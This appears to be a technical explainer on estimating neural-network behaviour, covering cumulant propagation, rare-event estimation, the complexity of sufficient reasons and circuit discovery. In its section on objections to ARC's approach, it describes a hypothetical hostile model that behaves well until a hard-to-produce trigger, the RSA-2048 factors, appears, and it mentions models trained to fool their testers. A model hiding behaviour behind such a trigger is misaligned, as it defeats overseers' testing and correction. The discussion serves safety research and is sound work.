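The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants, so the amount of computation grows quickly with K. But a higher K also makes the squared error shrink faster as the width n grows, in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wide layers help because different neurons in them are usually weakly correlated, so the terms the method leaves out are small.

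The variance of a single neuron does not shrink as the layer gets wider, so the method calculates cumulants with repeated neurons more precisely. For odd K, it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues removed both refinements, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

### How much faster it is

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of width n, their best method achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in O(n/ε²) time, where the O means that constant factors are left out. Sampling takes O(n²/ε²) time because it makes about 1/ε² forward passes and each layer has n² weights. At a width of 1,000, their method would be about 1,000 times faster than sampling if the constants were equal. It saves this factor of n by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form.

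The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.
- The number of hidden layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.
- ε² is at most of order 1/n², but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.

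For larger values of ε, Wu and colleagues prove only that a basic version of the method matches sampling, running in O(n²/ε²) time. The error in both theorems is an average over random weights, so the estimate could be poor for a few networks. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to ReLU and other activation functions.

Their experiments did use ReLU networks, with up to 256 neurons per layer and between two and 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network about 17 billion times. At width 256, the best versions of the method compared with sampling as follows when both used the same number of arithmetic operations:

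| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many runs. With four hidden layers, the method's squared error was in some cases more than 100 times smaller than sampling's, and the method beat sampling across budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on random sampling by at most a factor of ten.

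These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding duplicated work that a better program could avoid. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

The advantage is larger for rare events. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether the neuron's weighted sum exceeds 3, which makes the average output a probability. They gave the method about as many operations as 5,695 forward passes. Sampling with that many operations does worse than always guessing 0 when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, and sampling would need about six million forward passes to match that.

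### Rare outputs of trained language models

ARC had already tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in trained networks, with less success. Hilton describes experiments on transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. These were small, with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently at random, and the event was that the model gave a particular token, such as "tree", the highest probability of coming next. The researchers chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimation method about as much computing as 100,000 forward passes, and with that budget plain sampling would usually miss the event.

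The most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose we want to know the probability of 20 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, which is about one in a million. We can instead toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It gives 20 heads in about 12% of trials, and we multiply this fraction by (0.5/0.9)²⁰ to get the probability for the fair coin. For language models, the researchers used gradients to find the input tokens that made the target more likely, and drew those tokens more often. (A gradient measures how a small change in each input would affect the output.)

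ARC's own method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on random inputs and splits the last hidden layer's activations from each run into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, treating the two parts as independent. A thousand runs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the runs did. A sorting trick avoids checking the combinations one by one.

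Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Plain sampling and a method that fitted a bell curve to the activations did worst. Hilton counts importance sampling as a black-box method, but notes that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary because importance sampling uses gradients. Computing a gradient requires more than forward passes, so under the definitions used here both of the better methods inspect the network. The experiment therefore shows that inspecting the weights helped estimate how often rare outputs occur, although ARC's preferred method of inspection was not the best.

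Cumulant propagation doesn't solve the problem for trained networks. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method drops most of these. Wu and colleagues used the method's estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network's weights were no longer random after the first few steps.

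ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. For these networks, the explanation would contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. Turning the coefficients into an estimate requires summing an infinite series. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

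### A contest between sampling and inspecting

Estimation remains difficult even for random networks when they have many layers. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. AIcrowd limits the number of arithmetic operations and ranks programs by their squared error, with a bonus for using fewer operations than allowed. Programs may sample inputs, inspect the weights or do both. ARC strongly expected the best programs to avoid sampling entirely.

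The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced networks with 32 layers of the same width, and the second phase used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons.

Some contestants found that sampling was still useful at these depths. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026), a report on the 32-layer networks, describes spending most of the effort on an analytic method before finding that an improved form of sampling worked better. The final program scored 2.2 times better than ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing. For the second phase, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) averaged two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. This combination did better than covariance propagation alone because errors in different directions partly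 cancel.

Published reports may not represent the best entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) cites a contestant who looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten the contestant's own. Almost none of those 864 had a public description, so contestants with better analytic methods may not have published them.

### Objections to ARC's approach

*Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) points out that some of the information needed to estimate a behaviour's probability isn't in the model's weights. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two out of 10,000 messages. If the properties are independent, the probability that a message has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If the same two messages have all three, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times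 higher. The correlation depends on the people who write the messages, and the model may have learned nothing about it. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans, and ARC recommends his essays to readers who want to understand the objections.

ARC's answer at the time was that an estimator needs only as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi replies that he tried hard for a year to work out what this meant and never could. ARC has since proposed learning about the world from samples while still deducing the model's behaviour from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by an ARC researcher, argues that this is safe because training may have shaped a model to fool its testers, while nothing has shaped the rest of the world to do so. This is reasonable, but it brings back the limits of sampling. For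 example, a sample of 10,000 messages with no very unkind ones is far too small to rule out a rate of one in a million.

Matolcsi also objects that some bad behaviour may have a trigger that testers can't produce. For example, nobody has factorized RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A hostile model could behave well until its input contains the correct factors, which it can check with one multiplication. Any distribution that testers can write down will almost certainly give the factors a tiny probability. Even a perfect estimator would then return a number so close to 0 that training the model to reduce it would have no effect. ARC hopes to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as messages that contain the correct factors. The trigger would then have a large probability, but ARC has not shown how an estimator could work with such a distribution.

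Matolcsi also doubts that accurate estimates are possible for large models. As an example, he asks how likely ChatGPT is to end a reply of at least 100 words with "I want to kill you" if the prompt is ten random words from a dictionary. A vast number of stories could lead to that sentence, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities.

In 2026, an ARC researcher answered some of Matolcsi's broader criticisms in the comments on his *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC had once planned to accept some facts about a network's behaviour without explaining them, which made it hard to say when an explanation was complete. It now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to deduce from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of beating a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing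 out a number of games.

The new position is easier to test than the old one, but ARC has not yet passed such a test. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

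## Finding the fewest input features that explain a decision

A predictor can know that an agent takes only the second box in 97% of the versions of Newcomb's problem without knowing which details of the offer matter. If the agent always takes only the second box when that box might hold $1 million, the predictor can check that detail and ignore the rest.

A sufficient reason for a network's decision is a set of features whose current values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. For example, a journal editor gives a sufficient reason by saying that a paper was rejected for its length and font size. A contrastive reason is a set of features that we can change, leaving the others alone, to get a different decision. An editor gives one by telling an author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance.

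For example, take a museum with a main hall and two side rooms, where a corridor joins each side room to the hall. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a guard in the hall, and let x₂ and x₃ do the same for the side rooms. Both corridors have a guard at one end or the other if f = 1, where

f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃).

The Vertex Cover network from the first section computes this function for a graph with two edges. Suppose all three rooms have guards, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the answer is yes. The set {x₁} is a sufficient reason, because a guard in the hall covers both corridors. So is {x₂, x₃}. Both are subset-minimal, meaning neither stays sufficient if we remove a feature. But only {x₁} is a minimum sufficient reason, meaning no sufficient reason is smaller.

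The smallest contrastive reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Each shares a feature with every sufficient reason, as any contrastive reason must. Otherwise, we could change the decision without changing the features that are supposed to guarantee it.

### Removing one feature at a time

A simple greedy method finds a subset-minimal reason:

1. Start with the set of all features, which always settles the decision.
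2. Pick a feature and check whether the rest of the set settles the decision without it.
3. If so, remove the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

Checking whether a feature can be left out of the explanation is a verification problem, because it means determining whether any values of that feature and those already removed would change the decision. A network with n input features takes n verification queries, because each feature needs only one check. If removing a feature could change the decision when it was checked, it still could after more features are removed, since removing them only lets more inputs vary.

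The result depends on the order in which we try to remove features. If we try to remove x₁ first in the museum example, we succeed and end up with {x₂, x₃}. If we start with x₂, we end up with {x₁}. In a museum with 50 side rooms, starting with the hall would leave a reason with 50 features when one is enough.

Finding the smallest explanation requires searching over sets of features. With 100 features, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, and each needs its own verification query. In logical terms, the problem adds "there is" in front of the "for every" in verification: is there a set of at most k features such that, for every setting of the others, the decision stays the same?

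### Neurons, trees and networks

The effect of the extra quantifier depends on the model. Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. The simplest was the perceptron, a single neuron with a threshold. A lender's points system is an example. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home and 1 for having an account with the bank, loses 2 for a missed payment, and needs at least 4 for a loan. An applicant with a steady job, a home, an account and no missed payments has 9 points, 5 more than necessary.

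Changing these features would lower the applicant's score by 5, 3, 1 and 2 points respectively. To find a minimum sufficient reason, we fix the features with the largest effects first, until changing the rest can't lower the score by more than 5 points in total. With the job fixed, the other features could still lower the score by 6 points, which is too many. Fixing the home as well reduces this to 3, so the job and the home are a minimum sufficient reason. To find the smallest change that flips the decision, we change the features in the same order. Losing the job leaves the applicant with 4 points, which is still enough, but losing the home too leaves 1, which is too few. Sorting the features solves both problems in polynomial time.

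A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a decision. Checking a proposed reason is easy, because we can follow every branch consistent with it and see whether they all lead to the same decision. But finding a minimum reason is NP-complete. We can show this using a version of Dominating Set, an NP-complete problem. Suppose a firm wants the smallest possible team in the office over Christmas, and everyone who stays at home needs a more senior colleague on the team who can do their job. We build a tree that tests whether each employee is present, starting with the most junior. At the first absence, it tests whether any of the more senior colleagues who could do that person's job is present, and outputs yes if so. It also outputs yes if nobody is absent. When everyone is present, a set of employees is a sufficient reason for the yes exactly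 when it is an acceptable team, so a minimum reason is a smallest acceptable team.

For ReLU networks, the proof of Σ₂ᵖ-completeness starts from a problem that Umans had shown to be equally hard. Suppose a club has several lists of conditions and admits anyone who meets every condition on at least one list. The problem is to decide whether a given list contains k conditions that guarantee admission by themselves. A network can apply the club's rule to an applicant who meets every condition on that list, but a sufficient reason for admitting this applicant might use facts that aren't on the list. To prevent this, Barceló and colleagues make k + 1 sets of copies of those other facts and require the applicant to qualify with each set. A reason with at most k features uses nothing from at least one set, so the features it takes from the list must guarantee admission by themselves.

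These are their results for all four questions:

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the free features lead to a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

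Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is in an easier complexity class for the first. By this measure, trees are more interpretable than networks for all four questions, and perceptrons are more interpretable than networks for the first three. Neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall. The measure doesn't cover whether people can understand the answers, and they don't claim it is the right definition of interpretability.

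Deeper networks are also less interpretable in one sense, assuming a conjecture that a certain sequence of parameterized classes keeps getting harder. When k is the parameter and the weights have few digits, finding a change to at most k features that alters the decision is harder for networks with 35 hidden layers than for networks with five.

Simple models can become hard to explain when they are combined. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that two linear models are enough to make an ensemble, in which models vote, intractable to explain. For example, one linear model can accept a selection of items for a suitcase if they weigh at most 20 kg, and another if they weigh at least 20 kg. If both must accept, deciding whether any selection is accepted means deciding whether some selection weighs exactly 20 kg, which is NP-complete if the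 weights have many digits. Small ensembles of decision trees are easier to explain. With three trees of 100 branches each, we can check a proposed reason by going through the million combinations of one branch from each tree.

### Networks that add up their features

The sorting method also works for neural additive models, which give each feature its own small one-input network and add up the outputs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to bound how much each feature could lower the total, tightening the bounds only until they can rank the features. A binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features they need to fix. With 1,000 features, this search takes about ten queries on the full model.

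They compared this algorithm with greedy removal on three sets of data. In one version of greedy removal the order was arbitrary, and in the other it depended on how sensitive the output was to each feature. The table shows the average size of the reasons and the average time per reason:

| Data | Minimum reason | Greedy, arbitrary order | Greedy, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
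| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

Finding the minimum was much faster than greedy removal on two of the data sets but slower on the home-equity loans.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how much an additive structure helps in theory depends on the values features can take. If every feature has only a few possible values, a program can try every value of each feature, and finding a minimum reason takes polynomial time. If the features are real numbers, even checking a reason is coNP-complete, because a deep network with a single input can be hard to analyse. Finding a minimum reason then takes at most a polynomial number of queries to an NP solver, which is still easier than for ordinary networks unless the complexity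 classes are equal.

### Settling for a longer explanation

A person who has been refused a loan may not care whether the explanation is the shortest possible. A subset-minimal reason is just as true as a minimum one, and on the credit data a good order made it almost as short. However, on the breast cancer data the greedy reasons were four times as long as necessary, and a user who sees only a greedy reason can't tell whether a much shorter one exists.

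No fast method can guarantee a result close to the minimum either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that approximating the minimum size within a factor of n^(½ − ε), where n is the number of input features, is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any ε > 0. For a picture with 10,000 pixels and a small ε, this factor is nearly 100.

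Accepting any subset-minimal reason also lets the explainer choose which one to give. Suppose a lender's network approves every man, but only those women who have both a steady job and a home. The rule is the same as the museum's, with x₁ = 1 for men. If a man with a job and a home gets a loan, the lender can truthfully report that his job and home were sufficient, without mentioning that being a man was sufficient too. Requiring a minimum reason would expose the discrimination here, though not in every case.

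### Reasons that usually hold

We can also shorten explanations by allowing exceptions. A probabilistic sufficient reason keeps the decision the same with probability at least δ when we draw the free features at random. We can check a proposed reason approximately by sampling, which takes as little computation as estimating any other frequency.

Sampling does not guarantee that the selected features are sufficient to explain the decision. In another test on additive models, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On the credit data, this reduced the average reason from 3.8 features to 2.7 and the time from 133 seconds to 5. But only 31% of the sampled reasons were sufficient, and on the home-equity loans only 25% were.

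A probabilistic reason can also be empty. If a journal rejects 96% of papers, then for δ = 0.95 the empty set is the shortest sufficient reason for every rejection, but it doesn't help an author understand why their paper was rejected.

Finding a short probabilistic reason is harder still, because fixing another feature can lower the probability of the decision. Suppose a doorman admits a couple if both wear evening dress or neither does, and each person chooses at random between evening dress, jeans and a swimsuit. A couple arrives in evening dress and gets in. With both outfits fixed, the probability of admission is 1. With only one fixed, it is 1/3, since the other person must also choose evening dress. With neither fixed, it is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. If the threshold δ is ½, the empty set qualifies, but greedy removal starts with both outfits and stops there, because removing either one lowers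 the probability to 1/3.

According to the review in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), greedy removal quickly finds a subset-minimal ordinary sufficient reason for a decision tree, but finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard. In 2021, in the first study of the complexity of probabilistic reasons, Wäldchen and colleagues showed that finding one with the fewest features is NP^PP-hard for classifiers written as logical formulas. NP^PP includes questions of the form "is there a choice such that most cases succeed?", and by Toda's theorem it contains all of Σ₂ᵖ.

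Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend this result to ReLU networks and prove that approximating the minimum number of features within a factor of n^(1 − ε) is NP-hard. Listing all n features gives an explanation at most n times as long as the shortest one (unless the shortest is empty), so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 500.

If we set the free features to fixed baseline values, such as black for pixels, one forward pass can check a proposed reason, but finding the smallest one is still NP-complete. In the museum example, if the input has a guard in every room and the baseline has none, a set of rooms is a sufficient reason exactly when guards in those rooms cover every corridor, so finding the smallest such set is the Vertex Cover problem.

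### Explaining every decision at once

All of these reasons are local, since each explains one decision. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision for every input. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call a model more locally interpretable for a given kind of explanation if the local version is strictly easier to compute, and more globally interpretable if the global version is.

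Minimum sufficient reasons for ReLU networks are easier to find globally than locally. A global reason must include every feature that can ever change a decision on its own. It needs no others, because if changing any one of the remaining features never changes the decision, changing several of them in turn doesn't either. So there is only one subset-minimal global reason, and it is also the minimum. Finding it takes n verification queries on a pair of copies of the network, one per feature, to check whether changing that feature alone can change a decision. For the lender, one of these queries would show that gender can. The drawback is that a global reason often includes nearly every feature.

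Probabilistic global reasons can be shorter. They are based on how often two random inputs that agree on the fixed features get the same decision. For the doorman, this happens 51% of the time with no outfits fixed, 56% with one and 100% with both. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another feature never lowers this percentage, so greedy removal works again. If the inputs come from a stored data set, greedy removal takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, and it doesn't use the weights. The guarantee covers only the distribution that the data set defines, so it may not hold for an unusual input.

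### Sharing out the credit

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of selecting a set. The most common scores are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the profits of a joint venture. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are fixed and the others are random. If we fix the features one by one in a random order, the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when we reach i. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the formula

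φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i.

In the three-room museum, the average output is 5/8 when no features are fixed and 1 when all of them are. The scores split the difference of 3/8, or 9/24, among the rooms. The hall gets 5/24 and each side room gets 2/24.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they always add up to the network's output on the given input minus its average output. A fast way to compute them would therefore also give the average, which is #P-hard to compute for the same reason as exact frequencies. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for logistic regression, which is a single neuron that outputs a probability. For neural networks, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that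 the problem remains hard even if the missing features take fixed baseline values, so that v(S) needs no averaging.

Additive models are again an exception, but only if we explain the total rather than the decision. A feature's Shapley value is then its contribution minus its average contribution. In the lender's points system, a steady job is worth 5 points. If half of all applicants have one, its Shapley value for an applicant who does is 2.5. Applying the threshold for approval makes the features interact, and Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that computing the exact values is then #P-complete.

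Approximating a Shapley value, like approximating a frequency, takes much less computation than finding it exactly. If the features are independent and the output is between 0 and 1, we can estimate the value by drawing a random order of the features and a random input, then measuring how the output changes when we fix feature i. Each sample takes two forward passes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of about 74,000 samples is within 0.01 of the Shapley value with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Like a frequency, a Shapley value doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input.

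### Training a network to give its reasons

Engineers can train a network to output a reason with each decision, so they don't have to search for one afterwards. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add a second output that scores every feature from 0 to 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, they run the network again with those features fixed and the others altered. They penalize the network if its decision changes, and they also penalize long reasons.

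In one version, an attack searches for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the decision. The results on three collections of pictures were:

| Pictures | Pixels in the reason | Reasons that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

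On ImageNet, the network took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce a reason, while three older methods took between two and four and a half minutes on ordinary networks. This speed doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the network doesn't prove that its reasons are sufficient or as short as possible. Almost a fifth of the ImageNet reasons failed, and an attack can miss changes that a verifier would find. The method also requires control over training. A predictor given a finished agent's weights could use the method only by training the agent further, which might change the choices being predicted.

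## Finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour

A sufficient reason identifies the input features that settle a decision, but not the neurons that produce it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, with their connections, that produces a particular behaviour. Many of these researchers hope that networks implement each capability in a small circuit. If a predictor found a small circuit that always made the same choice as the whole agent, the predictor could run that circuit instead of the agent.

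The part of a network responsible for a behaviour, or circuit, can be defined in several ways. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines the main kinds of circuit exactly and determines how hard each is to find.

### Two neurons that do the same job

Suppose a network has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two identical hidden neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x). The network outputs yes if a + b is at least 1. When x is 1, the sum is 2, so the network outputs yes, and either neuron alone would have been enough. When x is 0, it outputs no.

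Removing a neuron, which researchers call ablation, means setting its output to 0. If we count only the hidden neurons, the definitions apply to this network as follows:

- A sufficient circuit gives the same answer as the whole network after we remove everything else. For the input 1, the sufficient circuits are {a}, {b} and {a, b}.
- A necessary circuit has at least one neuron in common with every sufficient circuit. The only one here is {a, b}, because {a} has nothing in common with {b}.
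- Circuit ablation looks for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer. On the input 1 we have to remove both.
- Circuit clamping fixes some neurons at a chosen value to change the answer. On the input 0, clamping a at 1 turns the no into a yes.
- Circuit patching copies the outputs of some neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying a's output from the run on 1 into the run on 0 gives a yes. To get a no from the input 1, we have to copy both neurons from the run on 0.
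- Circuit robustness asks whether the answer survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set. On the input 1 the answer survives the loss of either neuron but not of both.

Removing only neuron a or only neuron b would not change the behaviour, but it would be a mistake to conclude that neither neuron matters.

All of these methods count as inspecting the network. They use forward passes, but they alter or copy the outputs of hidden neurons.

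### One input or every input

Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it must match the network only on a given input or a finite set of inputs, and global if it must match on every input. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the interesting problem is finding a small one.

Deciding whether a network has a local sufficient circuit with at most k neurons is in NP, because one forward pass through a proposed circuit checks it. To prove that the problem is also NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues use a reduction from Clique. Suppose a manager wants a team of four employees who have all worked with one another. A network for this problem can look like this:

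1. There is one input, and its value is 1.
2. The first hidden layer has one neuron per employee, which copies the input.
3. The second hidden layer has one neuron for each pair of employees who have worked together. It outputs max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the outputs of the two employees' neurons, so it outputs 1 if the circuit includes both employees and 0 if either is missing.
4. The network answers yes if the outputs of the second layer add up to at least 6, the number of pairs in a team of four.

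If fewer than six pairs have worked together, there is no such team. Otherwise the network outputs yes, and we ask whether some circuit with at most ten hidden neurons also does. Such a circuit needs at least six pair neurons, so it can have at most four employee neurons. Four employees form only six pairs, so every pair must have worked together. The circuit therefore exists if and only if such a team exists.

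This network has one input, one output and two hidden layers, and all the weights are 1. The threshold and the size of the circuit depend only on the size of the team. Since Clique is W[1]-hard, finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if all of these numbers are small at once. Using shallow networks therefore doesn't make the problem tractable. Only the width of the hidden layers grows with the number of employees. If the total number of neurons is small, we can try every circuit. For example, 20 neurons have only about a million subsets.

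For global circuits, the question becomes whether there is a set of at most k neurons such that, for every input, the set gives the same answer as the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Part of the difficulty is that even checking a proposed circuit can be a hard verification problem. For example, the guest-list network has neurons c₁, c₂ and c₃ that each output 1 when a list breaks one of the host's conditions. Suppose we feed these into another neuron,

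h = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃),

and let the network answer yes if h is 1. If every input is 0 or 1, the network now says whether a guest list is acceptable. Without h it always answers no. The circuit without h therefore matches the network on every input if and only if no acceptable list exists, so checking it means showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution, the circuit is wrong on one input in about 10³⁰, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

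Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap between local and global problems partly explains interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches a network on the test data but not on other inputs. The theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always rule out such failures. However, the failures found so far may have a simpler cause, such as testing the circuit on too narrow a range of inputs. Sampling can still show that the circuit and network rarely disagree on inputs from the sampled distribution.

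### Which questions are hard

These are the main results of Adolfi and colleagues. Every problem marked "NP-hard" is also in Σ₂ᵖ. The next part explains how the two quasi-minimal problems relax the requirement that the circuit be small.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
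| Can clamping at most k neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce the desired answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive removing any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
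| Which neurons respond to a concept? | P | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal patched circuit | P | open |

Finding a small circuit stays hard, in the parameterized sense, even when the network has few layers, few outputs and small weights, and the circuit must be small. Patching is W[2]-hard in these parameters, and the other problems are W[1]-hard.

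Robustness is easier to check if we suspect only a few neurons. For one input and a set of 20 neurons, trying the removal of every subset takes about a million forward passes, however large the rest of the network is. The same method can cover every possible input only if the network has few input variables. With ten neurons and ten yes-or-no input variables, it again takes about a million passes.

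Adolfi and colleagues studied the number of sufficient circuits because a search is more likely to find one if there are many. Counting them exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. But a searcher only needs a rough estimate of the share of circuits of a given size that are sufficient, and testing random circuits provides one unless the share is tiny.

Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time method can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. This holds even for methods that make random choices and occasional mistakes. These results don't by themselves rule out a method whose circuits are never more than, say, twice as large as necessary, which would still be useful to most researchers.

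A polynomial-time program can translate each of the local NP-complete problems into a problem for a SAT solver, and Adolfi and colleagues recommend trying this. No such translation exists for the global sufficient circuit problem unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, because it would put that problem in NP.

### Questions with fast answers

Neuroscientists have long discussed "grandmother neurons", which would respond only to one's grandmother. To look for similar neurons in a network, we choose a concept and a threshold, then collect some inputs that contain the concept and some that don't. We run the network on each input and keep the neurons whose output reaches the threshold on every input with the concept and on none of the others. This takes one forward pass per input, plus a check of each neuron's outputs.

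A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the answer. In the two-neuron network, a and b both output 1 on the input 1 and 0 on the input 0, so both pass the test, but removing either one doesn't change the answer. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the problem would still be in P if we also required each neuron to have an effect when we intervene on it.

A more useful fast query looks for a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit give a different answer. The algorithm is a binary search:

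1. List the neurons in some order, and check that removing all of them changes the network's answer.
2. Remove the first half of the list and run what is left.
3. If the answer stays the same, try removing more of the list. If it changes, try removing less. Each time, go halfway between the longest removal known to be harmless and the shortest later one known to change the answer.
4. Stop when removing the first i neurons is harmless and removing one more changes the answer.
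5. Return everything after the first i neurons as the circuit, with neuron i + 1 as its breaking point.

As we remove more of the list, the answer may change several times. The search still works because it always keeps a harmless removal at one end of its range and a harmful one at the other, so a change from harmless to harmful must lie between them. For a network with a million neurons, the search takes about 20 forward passes after the initial check.

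However, the circuit may be far too big. Suppose only one of a network's 1,000 neurons affects the answer. If that neuron is first in the list, every removal the algorithm tries will change the answer, so it will return all 1,000 neurons. If it is last, the algorithm will return it alone. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the weights or gradients to put the neurons that seem least important first. This often helps, but it can't guarantee a small circuit. The circuit also may not match the network on inputs other than the one we chose, and finding one breaking point doesn't show whether the other neurons are needed.

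A similar algorithm finds a quasi-minimal patched circuit for a finite set of inputs. Patching that circuit gives the desired answer on every input in the set, and leaving out its breaking point changes the answer on at least one.

### Removing components one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced one of the best-known automated methods. The method goes through a network's components one by one and removes those that have only a small effect on the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that, because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard, such as finding a minimal circuit of limited size. They think it sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and fail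 on new inputs, and why its results vary widely between tasks.

This explanation is plausible, but the theorems leave open whether the method finds the smallest circuit in most of the networks that people study.

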